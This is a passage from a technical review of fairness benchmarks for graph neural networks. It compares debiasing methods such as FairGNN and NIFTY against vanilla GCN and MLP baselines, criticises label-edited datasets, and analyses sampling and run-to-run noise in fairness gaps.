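Several methods often widened ΔSP, the gap they were meant to narrow. NIFTY raised AUC-ROC on six of the nine graphs but widened ΔSP on eight. FairSIN raised AUC-ROC on five and widened ΔSP on six. With FairGB and BIND included, ΔSP widened in 30 of 51 results, though some of those changes were tiny. Only six results had both a higher AUC-ROC and a smaller ΔSP.

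Many of the differences are small enough to be noise. Sasaki gives variances instead of standard deviations, which suggest that the vanilla GCN's AUC-ROC varied between runs by about five points on Credit and Wikidata and six on DBpedia. FairSIN's gains on DBpedia and Wikidata are probably real, but its gain on Credit is less certain. All five methods in the table beat the vanilla model on DBpedia, but that model ranked people hardly better than chance.

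### Correlations and Pareto counts

Sasaki also calculated the correlation between AUC-ROC and ΔSP across all combinations of method, architecture and stopping rule. A positive value means that models with higher AUC-ROC tended to have larger ΔSP. The other columns count each method's Pareto-optimal results on five measures: accuracy, AUC-ROC, F1, ΔSP and ΔEO.

| Graph | Correlation | Vanilla | FairGNN | NIFTY | FairSIN | FairGB | Undersampling | FairDrop |
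|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.62 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bail | 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pokec-n, small | 0.38 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Pokec-z, small | 0.22 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Pokec-n, large | −0.23 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | – | 1 | 3 |
| Pokec-z, large | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | – | 6 | 0 |
| YAGO | 0.68 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 2 | 6 |
| DBpedia | 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 | – | 1 | 17 |
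| Wikidata | 0.87 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 9 | – | 3 | 13 |

Sasaki reads these correlations as evidence of a clearer trade-off on the three knowledge graphs than on the older datasets, but much of it may come from models that learned very little. Judging by the formula for the false positive rate, the vanilla GCN approved about 92% of future defaulters on Credit. FairDrop approved about 99%, which kept its ΔSP to 1.4 points, and its AUC-ROC was only 53. FairSIN identified somewhat more defaulters and ranked people better, but had a larger ΔSP. The correlation of 0.62 may therefore largely reflect the difference between models that approve nearly everyone and models that make some distinctions.

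Wikidata is a more extreme case. The vanilla GCN labelled almost everyone a politician and correctly classified only about 3% of non-politicians, compared with roughly 31% for FairSIN. Because a much larger share of men than women in the data are politicians, any model that begins to distinguish politicians from others will predict the label more often for men. FairSIN's wider gap is still a poor result for a debiasing method.

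On Bail, AUC-ROC had almost no correlation with ΔSP and a correlation of −0.54 with ΔEO. More accurate models tended to have smaller equal opportunity gaps, as one would expect, since a perfect classifier has a ΔEO of zero. On Credit, the correlation with ΔEO was +0.57, so the direction depends on the dataset. These correlations are across many different models and don't measure what happens to one model as its debiasing gets stronger.

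The Pareto counts do not show which method is best. FairSIN and FairDrop have the highest totals, with 46 each, but 30 of FairDrop's come from DBpedia and Wikidata. The vanilla models have 30, the same as FairGNN, and at least one result on the frontier for seven of the nine graphs. With five measures, it is fairly easy to avoid being dominated, since a model needs to beat each rival on only one of them. Each method has only 12 combinations of architecture and stopping rule, so FairDrop's counts of 13 and 17 on DBpedia and Wikidata must include something else, perhaps individual runs.

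### EDITS in anomaly detection

In *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection*, Neo, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested debiasing on a different task, anomaly detection, which looks for unusual nodes without training on their labels. Many detectors compress the graph with a GNN, try to reconstruct its edges and attributes, and flag the nodes whose data they reconstruct worst.

They built one graph of 47,712 Twitter users linked by who follows whom, and another of 9,892 Reddit users linked when they posted in the same forum within 24 hours of each other. The anomalies are users who shared more links to misinformation sites than to real news sites. The sensitive attribute is whether a user shared more links to right-leaning or left-leaning sites.

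The table shows AUC-ROC for four detectors on Twitter, followed in brackets by ΔSP, both averaged over 20 runs:

| Detector | No debiasing | EDITS | FairWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 44.3 (2.8) | 45.2 (0.7) | 48.8 (0.8) |
| CONAD | 55.8 (3.8) | 70.4 (28.9) | 53.6 (1.1) |
| DOMINANT | 56.0 (4.0) | 70.4 (28.9) | 53.5 (1.2) |
| VGOD | 73.6 (12.4) | 82.3 (17.2) | 60.2 (9.8) |

EDITS improved detection with CONAD by almost 15 points but widened ΔSP from 3.8 to 28.9 points. FairWalk narrowed the gap for every detector but lowered VGOD's AUC-ROC by 13 points. CoLA ranked users less accurately than random guessing would, so its small gaps are weak evidence of fairness.

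Differences in base rates could explain part of the wider gap. Neo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between political leaning and misinformation on Twitter. This figure is hard to interpret because the same table lists 0.51 for Credit, where Sasaki found a correlation of 0.08 between group and label. But if the association is strong, a more accurate detector must flag one group more often. Both labels also come from the links people shared, which may strengthen the association. Base rates can't explain the equal opportunity gap, which rose from 4.4 to 27.8 points with CONAD. The better detector found a much larger share of the misinformation sharers in one group than in the other.

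Neo and colleagues suggest that EDITS equalises attribute distributions overall rather than specifically between sensitive groups. That doesn't match its developers' definition, in which the loss compares those groups. They observe, more convincingly, that the three detectors that gained most use the whole altered graph, while CoLA samples small parts of it. EDITS adds many edges, about 97 million on Reddit, where it ran out of memory.

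They also deleted the sensitive attribute from the Reddit data, which changed almost nothing for the three better detectors. VGOD's AUC-ROC stayed at 72.1, and its equal opportunity gap fell from 47.2 to 47.1 points.

### Where the benchmarks agree and clash

FairGNN and NIFTY are the only debiasing methods in both node classification benchmarks. The next table compares their GCN results across the two benchmarks, using Sasaki's large Pokec samples because they have the same number of users as those in the other benchmark.

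| Method | Dataset | AUC change, Dong and colleagues | ΔSP, Dong and colleagues | AUC change, Sasaki | ΔSP, Sasaki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGNN | Credit | −5.9 | 20.6 → 2.5 | −0.8 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| FairGNN | Bail | +8.3 | 8.5 → 7.5 | −0.1 | 8.3 → 7.3 |
| FairGNN | Pokec-z | +5.3 | 10.4 → 2.1 | −2.3 | 6.3 → 6.7 |
| FairGNN | Pokec-n | +1.5 | 14.7 → 8.1 | −5.3 | 2.6 → 2.9 |
| NIFTY | Credit | −0.8 | 20.6 → 12.5 | +2.7 | 3.8 → 4.7 |
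| NIFTY | Bail | +1.0 | 8.5 → 7.9 | −0.9 | 8.3 → 8.8 |
| NIFTY | Pokec-z | −1.6 | 10.4 → 2.5 | −0.1 | 6.3 → 6.4 |
| NIFTY | Pokec-n | −0.3 | 14.7 → 2.4 | −0.1 | 2.6 → 3.8 |

Differences in the initial gaps explain some of the disagreement about fairness. The vanilla GCN's ΔSP on Credit was 20.6 points in one benchmark and 3.8 in the other, so there was far more to correct in the first. Merchant and Castillo's vanilla models also began close to parity, and debiasing often widened their gaps too. For these results, Sasaki stopped training at the best accuracy, regardless of the size of the gap. In Sasaki's analysis, the stopping rule accounted for up to 47% of the variation in ΔSP.

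The Pokec rows are the least comparable. The vanilla AUC-ROC is 95 in one benchmark and 64 to 67 in the other, which suggests that the two tasks had different labels.

NIFTY's average effect on AUC-ROC also differs in direction between studies. It lowered AUC-ROC by 2.5 points with GCN in Merchant and Castillo's study and by 1.3 in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, but raised it by 1.5 in Sasaki's. With H2GCN and the mixed rule, it raised AUC-ROC on all eight graphs on which it ran. Sasaki's search allowed NIFTY to alter as little as 0.01% of edges and attributes, and never more than 10%. If heavy noise causes much of NIFTY's usual loss, using settings with almost no noise would avoid it. However, this may also have weakened the debiasing. On YAGO with H2GCN, AUC-ROC rose from 68.2 to 77.1, but ΔSP also rose, from 7.3 to 17.7.

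The benchmark results are most consistent on Bail, where every method that debiases a GNN for group fairness left GCN with a ΔSP of 6.5 to 10.3 points. The base rates of the two groups differ by 7.5 points, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap of about that size. FairWalk, CrossWalk, REDRESS and GUIDE had smaller gaps of 2.0 to 5.1 points, but their AUC-ROC was 1.7 to 13 points below the vanilla GCN's.

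Neither benchmark shows how the loss varies between GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN. *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs* comes closer by testing several debiasing methods on GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, but it measures accuracy, not AUC-ROC. GCN and GraphSAGE lost the least accuracy overall. With adversarial debiasing, GCN reached small fairness gaps without losing accuracy, while there was a trade-off for GraphSAGE and GAT. The study's authors rank an edge-weighting method among the most effective, but it extends FairWalk, which they also created.

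A newer benchmark, *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026), compares vanilla architectures on Tolokers, a graph of crowd workers. The task is to predict which workers get banned, and the two groups are defined by education. GraphSAGE had a slightly higher AUC-ROC than GCN, 75.6 against 74.8, and a smaller ΔSP, 6.6 points against 9.0, although its ΔSP varied by 2.5 points between runs. But GraphSAGE's AUC-ROC differed by 13.7 points between the two groups, compared with 10.2 for GCN. GAT had the smallest gaps of the three on every measure and the lowest AUC-ROC, at 70.0.

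## Whether the test datasets need a graph at all

Most comparisons of debiasing methods use a vanilla GNN as the baseline. Qian and colleagues also tested an MLP, a neural network that ignores the edges. On Bail, the MLP ranked people better than a GCN did, with an AUC-ROC of 90.7 against 88.8, and its statistical parity gap (ΔSP) was 0.8 points against 7.4. If leaving out the graph improves both measures, the AUC lost by debiasing a GCN is a poor estimate of how much performance has to be given up for fairness on that dataset.

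### An MLP against GCN, FairGNN and NIFTY

Qian and colleagues tuned every model by grid search and averaged five runs with different seeds. They applied one early-stopping rule to all models. Among the epochs whose validation accuracy, AUC-ROC and F1 came within about 10% of their best values, it keeps the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. FairGNN and NIFTY both used GCN as their architecture. The cells show AUC-ROC, with ΔSP in brackets:

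| Dataset | MLP | Vanilla GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 90.7 (0.8) | 88.8 (7.4) | 89.1 (7.3) | 81.3 (5.0) |
| Credit | 71.4 (2.3) | 67.6 (11.5) | 69.0 (4.4) | 68.9 (8.6) |
| Pokec-z | 70.8 (2.8) | 74.9 (4.8) | 70.7 (2.4) | 70.5 (3.5) |
| Pokec-n | 72.1 (6.6) | 74.9 (7.8) | 70.4 (5.8) | 68.8 (5.7) |
| NBA | 72.5 (4.0) | 77.0 (2.0) | 76.3 (1.9) | 69.3 (6.2) |

On German, the MLP scored 72.5 and the GCN 73.8, a difference within noise. The MLP had a higher AUC-ROC than either debiased GCN on five of the six datasets. The exception was NBA, where FairGNN did better.

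On the social networks Pokec-z, Pokec-n and NBA, the GCN's AUC-ROC was 2.8 to 4.5 points above the MLP's, so the edges helped. Qian and colleagues' conclusion that the edges of all six datasets lack meaningful information is therefore too broad, though it fits the three semi-synthetic graphs better.

The evidence for the MLP's fairness advantage is also weaker than it appears. On Credit, its ΔSP averaged 2.26 points with a standard deviation of 4.51. Five non-negative numbers with that average can have a standard deviation of at most 4.52, which requires four of them to be zero. The published averages and standard deviations for accuracy and F1 are also almost exactly what would result if four runs approved everyone, with an accuracy of 77.9% and an F1 of 87.6%, and the fifth had 73.0% and 81.4%. The fifth run, the only one that did not approve everyone, would then have had a ΔSP of about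 11.3 points, about the same as the GCN's. The early-stopping rule makes this outcome more likely, since a model that approves everyone has no gap between groups and scores well on accuracy and F1.

On German, the MLP appears to have approved about 84% of bad risks, compared with 52% for the GCN, based on the formula for the false positive rate, so some of the MLP's smaller gap probably has the same cause. That explanation doesn't apply to Bail, where the MLP classified 88% of people correctly and predicted a positive label for few of those with a negative one. But the MLP was fairer than the GCN on Bail only by statistical parity, since its ΔEO was 4.4 points and the GCN's was 4.3. Because base rates differ between the groups, even a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP close to the GCN's.

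None of this affects AUC-ROC, and the MLP still ranked people better than the GCN on Bail and Credit.

### Why edges built from similarity add little

Agarwal and colleagues built German, Bail and Credit by computing the distance between every two people's attributes and converting it into a similarity, so that a smaller distance gives a higher value. They added an edge wherever the similarity reached 80% of the maximum for German, 60% for Bail and 70% for Credit. Anyone who has the attribute table can therefore reconstruct the edges. Write $X$ for the table, $A = f(X)$ for the edges, and $x_v$ and $y_v$ for one person's attributes and label. If the records are independent of one another, then

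$$P(y_v \mid X, A) = P(y_v \mid x_v)$$

Once a person's own attributes are known, the edges and the neighbours' attributes add no information about the label, so the best possible GNN can't beat the best possible model without a graph. In practice, a GNN could still learn more easily from limited data.

Errica (2023), in *On Class Distributions Induced by Nearest Neighbor Graphs for Node Classification*, studied that possibility for graphs that link each record to its $k$ most similar records. He modelled the neighbours as scattered around the person with variance $\sigma^2$. Their average is then

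$$h_u \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x_u,\ \sigma^2/k\big)$$

which is the person's own value plus some noise. The noise spreads each class out slightly, so the classes overlap more than before. Averaging separated the groups in the earlier income example because the friends' differences cancelled out. Neighbours chosen for being similar offer no such benefit, as they have nearly the same attributes to begin with.

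The model is a simplification, because real neighbours tend to lie towards the denser part of the data. This pulls averages towards the centre of a cluster and might sometimes help. Errica also searched for data distributions in which the graph would make classes easier to separate, and found none.

Errica's experiments are more direct evidence. He took eight tabular datasets and three citation networks, discarded the citation links, and built nearest-neighbour graphs from the attributes. In ten-fold cross-validation, none of GCN, GIN and a simple averaging network had a significantly higher F1 than an MLP on any of the 11 datasets, and some did worse. On a dataset about electrical grid stability, the MLP reached an F1 of 0.95, GIN 0.93 and GCN 0.82. Errica notes that such graphs have helped when only a few records have labels, probably because averaging makes the network less likely to fit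 noise. He didn't test fairness, and his graphs use a fixed number of neighbours, whereas Agarwal and colleagues used a threshold.

The edge counts that Qian and colleagues published show that the German graph's edges add little information about labels. About 59% of them join two people with the same label, and random pairing would give 58% because 70% of clients are good risks. On Credit, the share is 74%, against 66% for random pairing. On Bail, the gap is much larger, at about 78% against 53%, but a model can find the same pattern in the attributes.

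Whether uninformative edges hurt a GNN's performance depends on its architecture. GraphSAGE can learn to ignore a node's neighbours, which a GCN can't do. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on Bail, GraphSAGE reached an AUC-ROC of 91.3 and GCN 86.5. Training also matters. Sasaki's vanilla GCN reached 95.1 on Bail, well above Qian and colleagues' MLP, but nobody trained an MLP under the same conditions, which might have improved its score too.

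### What this does to the measured loss

On Credit, FairGNN's AUC-ROC was 1.4 points higher than the vanilla GCN's but 2.4 points lower than the MLP's. NIFTY's was 1.3 points higher than the GCN's and 2.4 points lower than the MLP's. A bank choosing a model for this dataset would have no reason to start from the GCN, so the comparison with the MLP is closer to the performance it would lose by debiasing.

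On Pokec-z, by contrast, FairGNN lost 4.1 points of AUC-ROC relative to the GCN and NIFTY lost 4.4. Both ended up within half a point of the MLP, with similar fairness gaps. Debiasing had removed nearly all the predictive benefit of the friendship data, and a developer could have reached the same result by leaving that data out. This outcome isn't inevitable, since a FairGNN run in Qian and colleagues' separate early-stopping experiment reached 73.5 with a ΔSP of 0.8.

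Debiasing a GNN is worthwhile only if the debiased model outperforms one that ignores the edges. Testing this requires graphs whose edges add predictive information to the node features.

### Seven graphs in which the edges help

Qian and colleagues built seven datasets. Syn-1 and Syn-2 are artificial. Each has 5,000 nodes with 48 attributes, half of which depend on the node's label and half on its group. The chance of an edge between two nodes depends on their labels and groups. New German, New Bail and New Credit keep the attributes of the original German, Bail and Credit datasets but have altered edges. Sport and Occupation come from Twitter, where an edge means that one user follows another. Each user's attributes are the average of BERT embeddings of their tweets. For Sport, these cover only the first five tweets from each athlete's account.

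The table shows AUC-ROC for the MLP and the vanilla GCN, and the change in AUC relative to the GCN for the two debiasing methods. ΔSP is in brackets throughout.

| Graph | MLP | Vanilla GCN | FairGNN: AUC change | NIFTY: AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 87.3 (1.8) | 94.6 (11.0) | −1.6 (1.8) | −6.1 (15.8) |
| Syn-2 | 78.5 (10.5) | 86.7 (22.0) | −3.9 (1.2) | −6.6 (31.9) |
| New German | 72.5 (7.3) | 87.2 (24.5) | −3.4 (18.9) | −7.1 (4.3) |
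| New Bail | 90.7 (0.8) | 96.4 (10.0) | −0.6 (9.3) | −9.4 (5.4) |
| New Credit | 71.4 (2.3) | 91.5 (16.9) | −7.3 (6.8) | −15.1 (6.9) |
| Sport | 73.5 (30.4) | 98.7 (81.1) | 0.0 (78.5) | −1.8 (70.2) |
| Occupation | 85.2 (21.4) | 87.9 (25.2) | −1.4 (22.8) | −4.6 (20.9) |
| Mean AUC change | | | −2.6 | −7.2 |

On every graph, the GCN beat the MLP, by between 2.7 and 25 points, and had a larger ΔSP. On the six older datasets, AUC fell by an average of 3.1 points with FairGNN, mostly because of the German dataset, and by 4.8 points with NIFTY. NIFTY therefore lost more performance when the graph was more useful for prediction.

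FairGNN kept part of the graph's benefit on all seven graphs, with an AUC-ROC above the MLP's on each. NIFTY's AUC-ROC was below the MLP's on New Bail and Occupation. On New Credit, the edges added 20 points to the GCN's AUC-ROC. FairGNN kept 13 of those points and NIFTY kept five.

The best results for debiasing are FairGNN's on the two artificial graphs. Compared with the GCN, it nearly closed the gap on both, losing 1.6 points of AUC-ROC on Syn-1 and 3.9 on Syn-2. About half the labels in these graphs are positive, and FairGNN's accuracy was 85% and 75%, so it can't have closed the gap by labelling every node positive. Qian and colleagues write that FairGNN improved every measure on these graphs, which is roughly true relative to the MLP but not to the GCN.

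FairGNN's result on New Credit is less impressive than the fall in ΔSP from 16.9 to 6.8 suggests. By the formula for the false positive rate, the vanilla GCN wrongly predicted that about 9% of future defaulters would not default, compared with about 60% for FairGNN. FairGNN's ΔSP also varied by 6.9 points between runs, more than its average of 6.8.

On Sport, by contrast, FairGNN preserved performance by changing very little. Its AUC-ROC stayed at 98.7, but nearly all of the gap remained, at 78.5 points. The base rates differ so widely on this graph that a large reduction in the gap would have lowered accuracy substantially. Without Sport, the mean loss rises to 3.0 points for FairGNN and 8.1 for NIFTY.

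NIFTY increased ΔSP on both artificial graphs. The increase on Syn-1 is within the variation between runs, but the increase on Syn-2, from 22.0 to 31.9 points, is not. One likely reason is that NIFTY flips a single sensitive column, and the 48 attributes don't include one. They are 24 numbers related to the label and 24 related to the group. Even if Qian and colleagues added a sensitive column, flipping it would not change the 24 numbers related to the group.

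NIFTY's large AUC losses seem to come from its normalised weights. In an ablation that Agarwal and colleagues ran on the original Bail graph, a GCN's AUC-ROC fell from 86.5 to 80.0 with only the normalised weights, and to 84.8 with only the new training loss. Dropped edges can't explain the large losses, because Qian and colleagues set NIFTY to drop only 0.1% of edges.

### Edges edited with the true labels

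To make the edges of German, Bail and Credit more useful, Qian and colleagues randomly deleted and added edges within categories defined by the true labels and groups of the two people each edge connects. For New German, they deleted 4,000 of the roughly 5,300 edges between men who were good credit risks and men who were bad ones, and added 2,500 edges between people with the same gender and label. They don't mention limiting these changes to people in the training set. If they didn't, the graph was built partly from the test labels that the models had to predict.

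New Credit is the clearest example, because it was made only by deleting edges. The text gives the number as 30,000, but the published totals imply 300,000. Every deleted edge joined a defaulter to a non-defaulter within the larger age group, which has 5,906 defaulters and 21,409 non-defaulters. The average defaulter in that group therefore lost about 51 edges and the average non-defaulter about 14. The share of a defaulter's neighbours who were also defaulters rose from about 28% to about 74%. A GCN can detect both the changed neighbourhood and the missing edges. Its AUC-ROC rose from 67.6 to 91.5, although no new data about the cardholders had been added.

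A bank couldn't build the New Credit graph for its current customers, because it would first need to know which of them will default. So the GCN's 20-point lead over the MLP on this dataset is not evidence that real credit data need a graph.

The design is defensible because edges in real social networks also correlate with labels that a model has yet to predict. About 95% of the edges in Sport and Occupation join people with the same label, because athletes mostly follow others in their own league and users mostly follow people in their own field. Every method also received the same edited graph, so the editing doesn't obviously favour FairGNN over NIFTY, but it does affect the size of the losses. On the three edited graphs, the mean loss was 3.7 points for FairGNN and 10.5 for NIFTY. On the other four it was 1.7 and 4.8, and on the two Twitter graphs, the only ones with naturally formed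 edges, it was 0.7 and 3.2.

The results also cover only two debiasing methods and only GCN. Tests of GraphSAGE and GIN would have been informative. On a graph like New Credit, where the number of edges has become a clue to the label, GIN's sums could use that clue more directly than an average can.

### Use of the old and new graphs since 2024

*Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the criticism of the older datasets and describes a plan to generate data with Qian and colleagues' approach. Sasaki calls Credit and Bail "essentially tabular data" and built the three knowledge graphs partly for that reason. But Sasaki's benchmark has no MLP, so it doesn't show how much the family and other relationships in those graphs help predict occupation. Errica had urged researchers to include such a baseline whenever they construct a graph from a table.

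*Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (2024) adopted Occupation, but tested it alongside Bail, Credit, NBA and both Pokec graphs. *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* has stayed with the older datasets German, Bail and Credit. *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data* (2025) describes German and Credit as real-world graphs. It assumes that their edges are independent of the unobserved causes of the attributes used for prediction, because the edges come from a separate set of columns. That is doubtful for Credit, where those columns record payments and probably share causes with the rest of a cardholder's finances.

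Two newer papers use artificial data to address the problem. *Grad2Fair* adds three artificial graphs to Bail, Credit and Pokec, including one with heavily biased attributes and fair edges, which can help show whether a gap comes from the attributes or the edges. *FairCAT-generated datasets for benchmarking fairness-aware GNNs* (2026) varies one property at a time, for example by splitting the groups 50/50, 70/30 or 90/10, and includes artificial versions of German and Pokec-n.

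*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* turns the German dataset into a graph by linking similar clients, but it also compares its methods with models that use the tabular data directly.

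## Why a single training run can mislead

NIFTY lowered GCN's average AUC-ROC in some comparisons and raised it in another, and PFR-AX gained on Credit in one test and lost 6.5 points there in the next. Some of this disagreement may be chance. Training the same network twice can give two different AUC changes, and so can testing it on different people. The usual remedy, averaging a few runs with different seeds, deals with only one of five sources of variation if every run uses the same split:

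| Source | What changes | Visible in the spread between seeds? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Initial weights, dropped edges, random masks | Yes |
| Split | Which people the model learns from | No |
| Finite test set | Which people happen to test the model | No |
| Early-stopping rule | Which epoch's model goes to the test | No |
| Tuning | Which settings the developer tries and keeps | No |

### Sampling error with 200 test clients

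German has 1,000 clients, so a 20% test set holds 200, about 140 of them good risks and 60 bad. The standard error of AUC-ROC is the typical distance between the measured value and the one an unlimited supply of similar clients would give. A widely used formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates it from the AUC-ROC itself, $A$, and the numbers of positive and negative cases, $n_1$ and $n_0$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

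$Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random positive cases both outrank the same negative case, and $Q_2$ the probability that one positive case outranks two negative ones. For $A = 0.70$, the numerator is 12.05 and the denominator is 8,400, so the standard error is 0.038. A model with a true AUC-ROC of 0.70 would score between 0.63 and 0.77 on 95% of such test sets.

The fairness gaps are less precise still. About 138 of the 200 clients are men and 62 are women. If a model approves 80% of each group in the long run, the difference between the two approval rates in one test set has a standard error of

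$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{138} + \tfrac{1}{62}\right)} \approx 0.061$$

or about 6 percentage points. By luck, men will come out ahead in some test sets and women in others. ΔSP is an absolute value, so these errors can't cancel, and this perfectly fair model would show an average gap of 4.9 points. In one test set out of 20 the gap would exceed 12 points. ΔEO counts only the good risks, about 100 men and 40 women. A model that approves 85% of them in both groups would show an average ΔEO of 5.3 points.

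More runs don't remove this bias. Runs with new seeds are tested on the same 200 clients, and even with a fresh test set each time, the measured gap would average 4.9 points instead of zero. The bias is much smaller for wide gaps. A true gap of 10 points would be measured as 10.3 on average, so a method that closed it completely would seem to reduce it from 10.3 to 4.9 and would look about half as effective as it was.

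The noise also depends on how many people a model approves. FairGNN approved nearly 99% of German clients in Qian and colleagues' test. At that rate, sampling alone would give a perfectly fair model a gap of one to two points, about the same as FairGNN's 1.8.

The same formulas give much smaller errors on larger datasets, again with 20% of people in the test set:

| Dataset | Test set | Smaller group | Standard error of AUC-ROC (points) | Standard error of ΔSP (points) | Average ΔSP of a fair model (points) |
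|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 200 | 62 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Credit | 6,000 | 537 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Bail | 3,775 | 1,863 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The calculation assumes an AUC-ROC of 0.70 on German and Credit and 0.90 on Bail, with 80% of people predicted positive on the first two and 37% on Bail. Credit has the largest test set, but its ΔSP is slightly less precise than Bail's because its smaller age group has few cardholders. The 2.5-point gap of Merchant and Castillo's vanilla GCN on Credit is small enough that a fair model could produce it by chance on a single test set of this size.

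These are probably underestimates. The formulas treat people as independent, but a GNN gives linked people similar scores, so it tends to be wrong about several of them at once.

### Comparing two models on the same people

Measuring a loss is easier than measuring a level. If a test set happens to contain many difficult clients, the vanilla model and the debiased model both score badly, and most of that bad luck drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. With standard errors $SE_1$ and $SE_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the two errors,

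$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\rho\, SE_1 SE_2}$$

If two models are tested on different sets of 200 German clients, the correlation $\rho$ is zero and the standard error of the AUC change is 5.4 points. If they share a test set and $\rho$ is 0.8, the standard error falls to 2.4 points. On Credit, the same correlation would give a standard error of 0.5 points. NIFTY's usual loss of a few points could easily be due to chance on a single German test set, but sampling error alone could hardly explain it on Credit. The 0.8 is an assumption, and $\rho$ would be lower for a method that greatly changes how clients are ranked.

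Pairing also makes estimates of changes in the gaps more precise. Suppose debiasing turns six women's rejections into approvals and changes no other predictions. The women's approval rate rises by 9.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.8 points, because only the changed predictions contribute to the uncertainty. Treating the two models as if they had been tested on different clients would give a standard error of about 8.6 points.

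Readers can rarely do this calculation themselves, because most papers report only a mean and a standard deviation for each model, not how the two models did on the same people or in the same run. Developers who still have the predictions can use a bootstrap. They draw 200 clients from the test set with replacement, recompute both models' results on them, record the difference, and repeat this a few thousand times. The range covering the middle 95% of the differences is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

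### Sixteen runs with the same seed

Repeating the same training often produces a different model, which adds variation beyond sampling error. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Shangshu Qian (not Xiaowei Qian, who led the audit of the graph datasets), Pham and colleagues trained 22 debiasing techniques and five baselines for image classification. They trained each 16 times with the same data, settings and seed, so the initial weights and the order of the data were identical. The models still differed, because parallel hardware does not always add numbers in the same order, and small rounding differences grow during training.

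For one technique, a gap based on statistical parity ranged from 27.3% to 39.9% across runs. This is the "12.6% fairness variance" in the paper's abstract, which is a range in percentage points rather than a statistical variance. A range tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation of 2.9 points is a better guide to how much a second run would differ. With the same code and seed, another network had a disparate impact score of 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in the next. Under the 20% threshold used in a US legal case, one of these models would pass and the other would fail.

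Such variation can reverse a comparison. Qian, Pham and colleagues tested gradient reversal, an adversarial method like FairGNN, on bias amplification, which measures how far a model exaggerates the link between group and label in its training data. In one run, gradient reversal scored 6.1%, against 7.8% for a run of the baseline, so it seemed to help. But over all 16 runs it averaged 8.7% and the baseline 7.4%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). In 14 of the 154 comparisons between a technique and its baseline, the technique was less fair on average but would have looked fairer in a lucky pair of runs.

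In 36 of the 103 comparisons where debiasing reduced the measured bias, it also made the bias vary more between runs than the baseline's did. A debiased model may therefore need more runs than the baseline. A survey of major conferences between 2016 and 2020 found 32 papers on fairness in deep learning, of which only 11 had repeated their training runs.

### Data order, and training on the whole graph

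Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, investigated why results vary between seeds. They trained a small network 50 times to predict from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000. The network learned from batches of 128 people, reshuffled every epoch. Across runs, the gap between men and women in average odds (the mean of the differences in true and false positive rates) ranged from about 6 to 9 points, while F1 stayed within about one point.

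They then varied one source of randomness at a time. When runs started from different weights but saw the data in the same order, their gaps rose and fell almost together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was only 0.04 for runs with the same initial weights but different data orders. The most recent batches had the most influence, especially on the smallest group, women with high incomes. The share of people whose prediction changed during late training was almost twice as large in that group as in any other.

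Within a single run, the fairness gap varied from epoch to epoch about as much as it did between runs. Ganesh and colleagues therefore suggest measuring fairness at many epochs of one run, instead of training many times, to save compute.

This shortcut may not work for GNNs. A GCN usually trains on the whole graph at once, so every update uses all the labelled people and there is no order to shuffle. Other randomness can enter at each epoch, such as GraphSAGE's neighbour samples, FairDrop's dropped edges, NIFTY's altered copy of the graph and FairVGNN's masks. These may affect the gaps more or less than reshuffling does, and Ganesh and colleagues did not test any graph model.

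Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, tested GNNs but not their fairness. They trained GCN and GAT on the whole graph, 50 times on each of seven datasets, and changed only the initial weights. GCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.2 points. Predictions for individual nodes were less stable, and two runs of GCN disagreed on 1.6% to 10.5% of nodes, depending on the dataset. On a network of computer products sold by Amazon, a node misclassified in one run had a one-in-three chance of getting a different prediction in another.

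So initial weights matter in a GNN, although they hardly mattered in the census experiment. When Klabunde and Lemmerich also fixed the seed, GCN gave exactly the same result every time, but GAT sometimes gave different results. Depending on the software, some GCN experiments may therefore not have the variation seen between identical runs of image classifiers.

ΔSP can change between training runs even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose two runs disagree on 4% of the German test clients, which is about five or six men and two or three women. If each change is equally likely to go either way, ΔSP before taking the absolute value will typically shift by 3 points between runs. On Credit it would shift by 0.9 points. The shift could be larger if the changes share a direction, for instance when all scores drift towards the cut-off.

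Klabunde and Lemmerich found that predictions varied more between training runs for nodes with few or unimportant connections, in deeper models, and when fewer nodes had training labels. If one group is more peripheral in the graph than the other, predictions for that group may also be less stable, but they did not study groups of people.

Results also vary with the data split. Shchur and colleagues showed in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (2018) that different splits of the same graph can produce very different rankings of GNN architectures. Sasaki changed the split in each of five runs, and the vanilla GCN's AUC-ROC on Credit varied by about five points. Sampling error in the test set would explain less than one point, so most of the variation must have come from training on different people or from different random choices and settings.

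### Early stopping and tuning

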